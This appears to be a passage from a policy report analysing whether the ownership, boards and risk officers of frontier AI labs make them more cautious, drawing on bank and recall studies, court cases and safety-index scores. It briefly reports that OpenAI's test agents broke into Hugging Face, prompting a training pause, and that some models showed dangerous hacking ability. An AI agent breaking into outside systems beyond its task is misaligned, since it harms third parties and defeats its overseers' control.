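None of these studies can rule out that banks that already took more risks recruited more financiers, but they are still a good reason not to assume that adding AI experts to a board will make a lab careful. It probably matters whether those experts have spent their careers making models more powerful or finding out how they fail.

### A risk officer with a line to the board

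Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large US banks on how seriously they took risk management. Four of the six items were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether it included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

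The measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days each year, which was 4.7 per cent. Between 1995 and 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's score was associated with a 5.4 to 13.2 per cent reduction in that figure the following year, which would bring it down to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

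Careful banks may both appoint strong risk officers and avoid risk. The result held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, so a permanently careful culture can't be the whole explanation. A bank might still have tightened its controls and cut its risks at the same time for some other reason. Culture does seem to matter, because the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade and did no more than other banks to strengthen it.

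By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one did not distinguish one bank from another. Aebi and colleagues found that, among 372 US banks, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than other banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Only 49 of the banks had a risk officer on their executive board, so the comparison probably depends on a few banks.

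Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more financially experienced directors tended to have weaker risk management, perhaps because directors who trust their own judgment see less need for someone whose job is to challenge it. This may help explain why expert boards did badly in the crisis.

It is harder to show that a law can create this kind of caution. After the crisis, the US Congress required large banks to set up a board risk committee. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan et al., 2024) compared banks that had to create a committee with banks that already had one, and found that the requirement did not reduce risk.

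### Faster recalls of medical devices

Product recalls are a more direct measure of caution than share prices. A company that recalls a dangerous heart implant gives up sales to protect patients, which is closer to what a lab does when it withdraws a model. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 listed companies between 2002 and 2013. Boards that included women announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, or 35 per cent faster, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. These figures imply a delay of roughly 52 days for boards that included women and 80 days for all-male boards.

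Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) report in *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* that companies made serious recalls faster only when their boards had at least two women. Companies with more female directors also recalled more products with minor defects. Wowak interprets this as a sign that they hid problems less, in INFORMS's *Better Gender Balance in the Boardroom Linked to More Responsive Recall Decisions*.

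The study followed the same companies over time, so lasting differences between companies can't explain the result. But a company that adds women to its board may be improving its safety management at the same time. Adding women also doesn't make every company more cautious. At German banks, executive teams took more risk after retirements brought in more women.

The need for at least two women may arise because a newcomer finds it hard to hold out against the rest of the board without a second person who shares her doubts. If so, a lab that adds one safety researcher to its board may see little change.

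### What Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors never heard

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that tests had repeatedly found listeria in the factories in 2013 and 2014 but managers hadn't told the board. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule about what managers had to report.

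In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against Blue Bell's directors proceed. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and must then respond to its warnings. Blue Bell's directors pointed out that regulators inspected the factories and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court held that neither could replace the board's own system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" to a company that sold only food.

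Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers raised the subject only when they chose to, and that employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the directors. It also alleged that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and let the planes keep flying. A Delaware judge allowed the main claim to go ahead in 2021, and the directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

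A board safety committee can act only on problems that somebody finds and reports. Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

The duty to monitor is also weak. Directors break it only if they act in bad faith, so even a mediocre reporting system will usually satisfy it. A board that hears about a danger and honestly decides to accept it is generally safe from liability. Most successful suits have concerned companies that broke the law, and judges are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. Any money that shareholders win goes to the company, not to the victims.

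No court has yet applied the duty of oversight to a frontier lab's models. But OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies that sell little besides AI, much as Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream. Their directors would be taking an obvious legal risk if they got no regular reports on what new models could do. The duty should help directors learn about dangers, but it won't make them more willing to give up money to avoid those dangers.

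### The labs' directors by background

The table lists each director once, by main career. For OpenAI's nonprofit, it uses Weiss's list of directors as of February 2026 and adds Paul Christiano, who joined in September. For Anthropic, it shows the board in early October 2026, when one of the seven seats was vacant. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it shows the directors whom shareholders elected in 2025.

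| Background | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | Zico Kolter | Dario Amodei | None |
| AI safety | Paul Christiano | None | None |
| Finance | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yasmin Razavi | Martin Chávez, John Doerr, Roger Ferguson, Ram Shriram, Robin Washington |
| Technology and other business | Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Bret Taylor | Daniela Amodei, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | Sergey Brin, Larry Page, Sundar Pichai |
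| Government and military | Paul Nakasone | None | None |
| Other science and medicine | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | None | Frances Arnold, John Hennessy |

The categories are rough. Kolter and Dario Amodei have published research on AI safety, and Brin has worked on Google's Gemini models. Liddell served in the White House, and Ferguson was vice chair of the Federal Reserve. Narasimhan runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Desmond-Hellmann led drug development at Genentech, so both know an industry that must show its products are safe before selling them.

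Directors from business and finance hold a majority on all three boards, with five of the nine seats at OpenAI's foundation, five of six at Anthropic and eight of ten at Alphabet. The only AI researcher on Anthropic's board is its chief executive. If he told the other directors that a model was safe, none of them could use experience of building one to check his reasoning. OpenAI's two specialists are outsiders and so more independent, but neither has a vote on the board that runs the business.

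Outside directors can have conflicts of interest too. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs an AI startup called Sierra. He has said he will step aside from decisions where the two companies' interests might overlap.

### Who signs off a release?

At the four labs below, managers make the decision. They differ in how much their published policies involve the board:

| Lab | Who approves a release | Role of the board |
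| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates, on an internal group's advice | The foundation's safety committee hears about major models and can stop them |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Managers inform the board and the trust before release |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Internal review councils | None set out for Alphabet's directors |
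| Meta (2025 framework) | A group of senior managers | None set out |

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the directors could object to a release, but the two managers didn't need their approval. Anthropic replaced that policy in 2026, and its prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say, as Stokel-Walker reports.

Any of these boards could order its chief executive to delay a release, but only if the directors learned of the danger beforehand. At Alphabet and Meta, directors would hesitate to give that order if the founders disagreed, since the founders can vote them out.

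Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that whoever controls a decision needs information, authority, independence and time. They compare the labs with a rocket launch, which goes ahead only if every station answers "go", whereas OpenAI's internal advisers have no such veto.

### Do insiders know best?

Weiss describes two ways a decision-maker can fail the public. Conflict costs arise when managers release a product for profit, knowing that it does more harm than good. Competence costs arise when they misjudge the product's effects in good faith. Disinterested directors should reduce conflict costs, but Weiss doubts that they can judge the technology as well as founders who have worked on it for years. When the danger is mainly technical, he thinks a profit-seeking founder may make better decisions than an outsider who wants safety.

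Suppose a lab finishes twenty models, of which four are dangerous. The founder recognises all four but releases two of them for the money. An outside director recognises only three and stops them, but also stops four safe models by mistake. She releases one fewer dangerous model than the founder but withholds four more safe ones, so she is the better decision-maker if releasing a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm as withholding a safe one. That may not be true of a chatbot that gives bad travel advice, in which case Weiss would be right. If the dangerous models could help someone start an epidemic, she could stop far more safe models by mistake and still do better than the founder.

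Weiss himself notes that outsiders can rely on some of what founders tell them. If a founder who stands to profit warns that a model is dangerous, the directors have no obvious reason to doubt him. They are more likely to err when he says it is safe and they don't believe him. However, the directors benefit from his knowledge only if he shares bad news, which Blue Bell's managers allegedly failed to do.

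The argument also fits a young startup better than a frontier lab. Weiss expects the founders' advantage to be greatest before there is a product, whereas the chief executive of a company with thousands of employees learns about most tests from reports, as directors do. Even OpenAI's engineers were slow to recognise the signs of the Hugging Face breach. Some dangers depend more on how people will use a model than on how it works. Weiss calls the ability to foresee them a policy skill, and a retired general or a doctor may have more of it than an engineer.

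Outside directors know less than insiders about most models, but this matters less as the possible harm grows. They can also learn more from other sources, such as outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised these evaluators the same access as employees. If the evaluators reported to directors as well as to managers, the managers couldn't soften the findings first. The evaluators would be less independent if the lab could choose them, pay them, and replace them with friendlier ones.

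In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett proposes a permanent internal audit team that checks a lab's risk management and reports directly to the board. Such a team could have told OpenAI's former directors whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. But auditors mostly check whether people followed procedures, so they may miss a danger that no procedure covers.

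The bank studies offer the strongest support for a senior risk officer who reports to the board. Anthropic has a somewhat similar role, the responsible scaling officer, which it gave in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He has the rank and knowledge to challenge a release, but he also helps lead the work he has to judge, and his shares may lose value if he delays a release. An officer whom only the board could dismiss, and whose pay didn't depend on sales, would be more independent. The job would still be harder than that of a bank's risk officer, who has decades of loan losses to learn from.

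Such an officer would also need a way to make the board act in time. A lab could automatically hold any release he objected to until the directors had answered him in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want outsiders to watch the lab test the hold, because nobody knows whether it works until someone has used or tested it.

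## Do AI labs with different owners behave differently?

The two labs with mission guardians, Anthropic and OpenAI, get the highest safety ratings. The ratings can't show that the guardians are the reason, because reviewers include a lab's structure in its rating and the two labs have much else in common. Decisions that required a lab to give something up are better evidence. They suggest that the beliefs of a lab's leaders matter more than its legal structure, and that competition has led labs of every kind to weaken their promises.

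### How nine companies scored

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, first sent each company a survey and collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. The experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on, with 0.3 more or less for a plus or minus), averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six results.

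Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The last two columns below show each total recalculated from the published letter grades, with and without the governance and accountability area. The recalculated totals are lower than the published ones because the letter grades round scores down.

| Company | Who controls it | Published total | From letter grades | Without governance |
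| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A trust and the co-founders | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | A foundation | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | The founders of its listed parent | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | Its founder | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai (China) | Founders and investors | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | A listed parent whose senior partners nominate most directors | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
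| xAI | Elon Musk | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Its founder | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mistral (France) | Founders and investors | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The two labs with guardians average 2.47. The four that founders control (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) average 1.11, and the other three average 0.69. But the founder-controlled labs range from 0.47 to 2.01, a wider gap than that between their average and the guardian labs' average.

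In a random ranking, two companies chosen in advance would take the top two places one time in 36, so luck is not the most likely explanation. But Anthropic and OpenAI aren't independent cases, because Anthropic's founders brought many of their ideas about safety from OpenAI.

Part of the pattern is also circular. Company structure is one of the four governance indicators, so a reviewer can give a lab a higher score for having a trust, and that score then looks like evidence that labs with trusts are safer. However, removing the whole governance area leaves the published order unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie, and reduces Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.60 to 0.46.

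The founders' beliefs are harder to remove from the scores. One indicator measures whether a company's leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks. In its notes for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed four Anthropic co-founders who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A lab whose founders fear AI therefore gets some credit regardless of what the lab itself does.

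Disclosure matters too, as the five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. The same was true in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. Between the two editions, Meta started answering and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Elon Musk controlled xAI throughout. Answering the survey is itself one of the index's indicators, and it gives reviewers more to praise, though companies with something good to report may also be more willing to answer. xAI also had other problems, since people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children.

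The top three labs' scores barely changed between the editions. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01. DeepSeek fell from 1.02 to 0.47 under the same founder. Some of these changes may come from the method, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The panel changed only slightly, as two of its eight reviewers left and one joined.

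Differences between countries also complicate the comparison. American companies own the top four labs, and all three Chinese companies are in the bottom five. Reviewers thought the Chinese companies' marks largely reflected what Chinese regulators require. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios also notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. A panel that worried less about catastrophe might have ranked the companies differently.

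### What their safety policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, judged companies only on their published safety policies. It scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33 per cent, well above the median of 18 per cent.

Below them, the order had little to do with who owns each company. G42, which has close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, came third with 24 per cent, though SaferAI had helped write its policy. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, the reverse of their order in the index. Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder can outvote the other shareholders, both scored 18 per cent, ahead of Musk's xAI at 16 per cent.

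Anthropic's first place depends on the weight given to governance, which makes up a quarter of this score and covers matters such as audits, risk officers and board oversight. Without it, OpenAI leads with 33 per cent, Anthropic drops to 29 per cent, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie on 23 per cent.

A good policy also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. xAI had promised to share the results of its safety evaluations, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. Its draft policy had set limits on how dangerous a model's abilities could become before the company had to act. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking, and xAI left the limits out of the final policy it published a month after the release.

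### What labs have given up

It is harder to fake a decision that costs money, time or customers. These are some of the best-known decisions since 2019, cautious and otherwise, with their costs where anyone has stated them:

| Date | Decision | Known cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, for fear of misuse | Little, since GPT-2 wasn't a product |
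| June 2020 | Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition software | Not published |
| 2021 to 2022 | Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from general release | The early lead in chatbots |
| 2022 | Anthropic held back the first version of Claude | Perhaps the same lead |
| February 2023 | Google hurried to announce Bard, its answer to ChatGPT | About $100 billion of market value in a day, after Bard made a mistake in an advertisement |
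| June 2023 | Meta withheld Voicebox, a speech generator, for fear of misuse | Not published |
| May 2024 | OpenAI compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week | None known |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model with public weights for more safety tests | About three weeks |
| September 2025 | Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue |
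| February 2026 | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other federal business |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause | None at once |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability | Not published |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused training after its test agents broke into Hugging Face | Not published |
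| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | At least six weeks |

Anthropic made more of the cautious decisions on this list than any other lab, and its decisions have the largest stated costs. But the list is uneven because companies usually announce their own cautious decisions, while outsiders learn of hasty ones from leaks. The Washington Post reported the GPT-4o case two months after the launch, and OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners.

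Companies with ordinary owners have also held products back. Amazon, which has no trust or foundation, gave up police customers during the protests after George Floyd's murder. Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT existed, but in December 2022 its executives told staff that the company had to move more carefully than a startup because it had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. It had a nonprofit board to protect its mission, but Helen Toner later said the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

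Google moved more slowly than a lab with guardians because it was concerned for its reputation, until a rival's success made waiting expensive. Most other cautious decisions at conventionally owned companies involved side products, such as Voicebox, rather than their main models. There is no public case of Google, Meta or xAI delaying a flagship model for months because of a catastrophic risk.

### One demand, several labs

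In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026 it wanted suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Labs with different owners therefore faced much the same demand at about the same time, which is the closest thing to an experiment in the record.

Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost its contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) recounts. That label also threatened its business with other military contractors. xAI pledged to serve the military "without ideological constraints", according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI reached its own agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal.

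The contract itself was small for a company with annualised revenue of about $14 billion, but Anthropic couldn't know how far the government would go. Anthropic also benefited, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days. The refusal may therefore have hurt the company less than it seemed to at the time.

Anthropic's models were used in war despite the refusal. The institute's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When a reporter asked Amodei about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not break the company's rules, because a human had made the final decision.

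Of the two labs with mission guardians, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the other made a deal, so having a guardian doesn't explain the refusal. The refusal also can't be due to the trust's directors controlling Anthropic's board, because they became a majority only afterward, in April.

### Promises to pause

In February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, a commitment in its safety policy to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing.

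The other leading labs also loosened their safety commitments. OpenAI's revised policy lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. According to the institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier policies, and Meta weakened its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies across the industry.

When labs' safety commitments depend on what competitors do, one lab's lower standards can spread to the others. Suppose four labs each promise two months of testing unless a rival does less. If one lab cuts its tests to two weeks, the other three can do the same without breaking their promises. SaferAI's study warned about clauses that measure risk relative to competitors, and about wording such as "may consider", which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

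A unilateral pledge risks letting less careful rivals get ahead. That is a reasonable argument for changing the pledge, but the same risk existed when the labs made their promises. The promises had become harder to keep by 2026, because the labs had far more money at stake and were much closer to the abilities that might have triggered a pause.

The four labs answer to a trust, a foundation and two sets of controlling founders, yet all moved in the same direction. This is the clearest evidence available that competition can outweigh differences in ownership, at least for written promises.

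### How much did Anthropic's delay achieve?

Anthropic postponed a training run even though it had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. Amodei said the company had not had a security incident and would wait longer than six weeks if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The delay was costly for Anthropic but made little difference to the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks and could begin the later run with better methods.

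The group expects more from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. If the wait stayed in force while AI took over AI research, the group thinks it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

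These forecasts are very uncertain, and they cover only timing. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. If it succeeded, the delay could have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have otherwise. But the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic's structure has slowed AI down.

### "Not a safe AI company"

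On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

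The signers included people who rarely agree, such as the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, the economist who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, also signed, as did people with links to Anthropic's competitors, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI.

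According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the center said that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic did drop those commitments. The lobbying charge is more disputed. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, and wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November,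 Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The institute's reviewers had praised Anthropic in 2025 for supporting California's SB 53.

Amodei defended the company's broader strategy twelve days after the statement appeared. He wrote that Anthropic wants to show that responsible practices are possible and to use competition for staff and customers to spread them. He denied that the strategy meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He admitted that the company had made many mistakes and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, but thought its record supported the strategy overall.

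The statement and the index are compatible, because a lab can be the most careful of nine and still not be careful enough. The institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first, and several of them also said that both it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving AI and risking an irreversible loss of control. For studying the effect of ownership, though, how the labs compare matters more than whether the best one is careful enough, and the only comparison in the statement is that Anthropic's rivals are racing too.

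### Owners, founders or rivals?

There is little evidence in the record that ownership causes caution. If it did, a lab would behave differently when its owners changed and much the same when its leaders did. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon and dropped its pledge to pause in the same month, under the same owners. Google DeepMind and Meta both answer to founders of listed companies, yet their scores in the index differ by 0.69 points, while Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's differ by 0.27.

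The beliefs of a lab's founders fit the facts better than its structure does. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, the year before it created its trust. Google DeepMind's leaders asked for an independent structure and never got one, but their lab scores nearly as well as OpenAI. Perhaps cautious founders make a lab careful and also want unusual structures, in which case the structure reflects the founders' caution but doesn't itself make the lab careful.

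The best counterexample is Musk, who signed an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months, then launched xAI the same year. He has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals and has enough votes to do as he likes, yet xAI received a failing grade. Founders' public fears are evidently a poor guide to what their companies will do once they are competing.

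Competition could explain why labs with different owners behave alike. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 wrote that its staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). He thought they believed no rival would be as responsible, while OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. If he is right, the two labs behave alike despite quite different beliefs. But competition alone can't explain why the labs gave the Pentagon different answers.

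Labs also influence one another, so comparing them is less reliable. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. If so, Anthropic's structure could make every lab more careful without making Anthropic stand out. The reviewer who blamed Anthropic for weakening everyone's policies was claiming that this influence can also make labs less careful.

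The most plausible explanation is that a lab's caution depends largely on its leader's beliefs, within limits set by competition. Ownership matters mainly because it determines whether investors can remove a leader who accepts a loss for the sake of safety. If so, Anthropic's structure would help a cautious chief executive but would not restrain a reckless one. There are so few labs that this judgment rests on a handful of cases, and one or two well-documented decisions could overturn it.

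### Studying a lab before and after a change

Critics expect Anthropic's flotation to test its commitment to safety, as McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports. Researchers could turn this into a proper test by comparing Anthropic before and after the flotation with other labs over the same period. Suppose they measured how many days each lab spent testing a finished model:

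| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Comparison labs | 40 | 30 | −10 |

All the labs became faster in this invented example, perhaps because AI had made testing quicker. The estimated effect of the flotation is only the extra change at Anthropic:

(45 − 60) − (30 − 40) = −5 days

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of anything about Anthropic that stays the same, including its founders' beliefs, and of anything that affects all the labs equally, such as a general increase in competition.

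Unfortunately, labs release too few models for the method to work well. Suppose testing times typically vary by 20 days from one model to the next, and that each of the four averages in the table comes from eight models. The standard error of the estimate would be

√(4 × 20² ÷ 8) ≈ 14 days

so researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about 28 days or more. They would probably miss a cut of five days, or even a fortnight.

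The flotation is also a weak test of whether ownership affects behaviour, because the co-founders kept control. If Anthropic's behaviour stayed the same, that would show only that new shareholders make little difference when they can't outvote the founders. Anthropic also had months to prepare, so it may have started behaving like a listed company long before November.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring changed more, but it changed several things at once. It removed the caps on investors' profits, which might encourage rushed releases, and gave the safety committee explicit power to halt a release, which should discourage them. If testing times stayed the same, the two effects might have cancelled out.

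A founder's departure would be more informative, especially if it were sudden and unrelated to safety. If Amodei fell ill and Anthropic stayed just as careful under a successor, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff would deserve more of the credit. If Anthropic became much less careful, its caution had probably come from him.

Researchers could get many more observations by studying people inside one lab. Anthropic's employees can sell their shares only after dates the company set before it went public. Over a year, the staff who test its models probably make hundreds of small decisions about whether a problem is serious enough to report. If the same people report fewer problems in the weeks before they can sell, their shares are probably affecting their judgment. Researchers would have to allow for releases and earnings reports that fall near the same dates.

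Only someone with access to internal records could do this. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic might be able to, if their agreement allows it. They could also record who asked for each delay, who opposed it and who made the final decision. That would be direct evidence of how owners, founders and competitors influence a decision.
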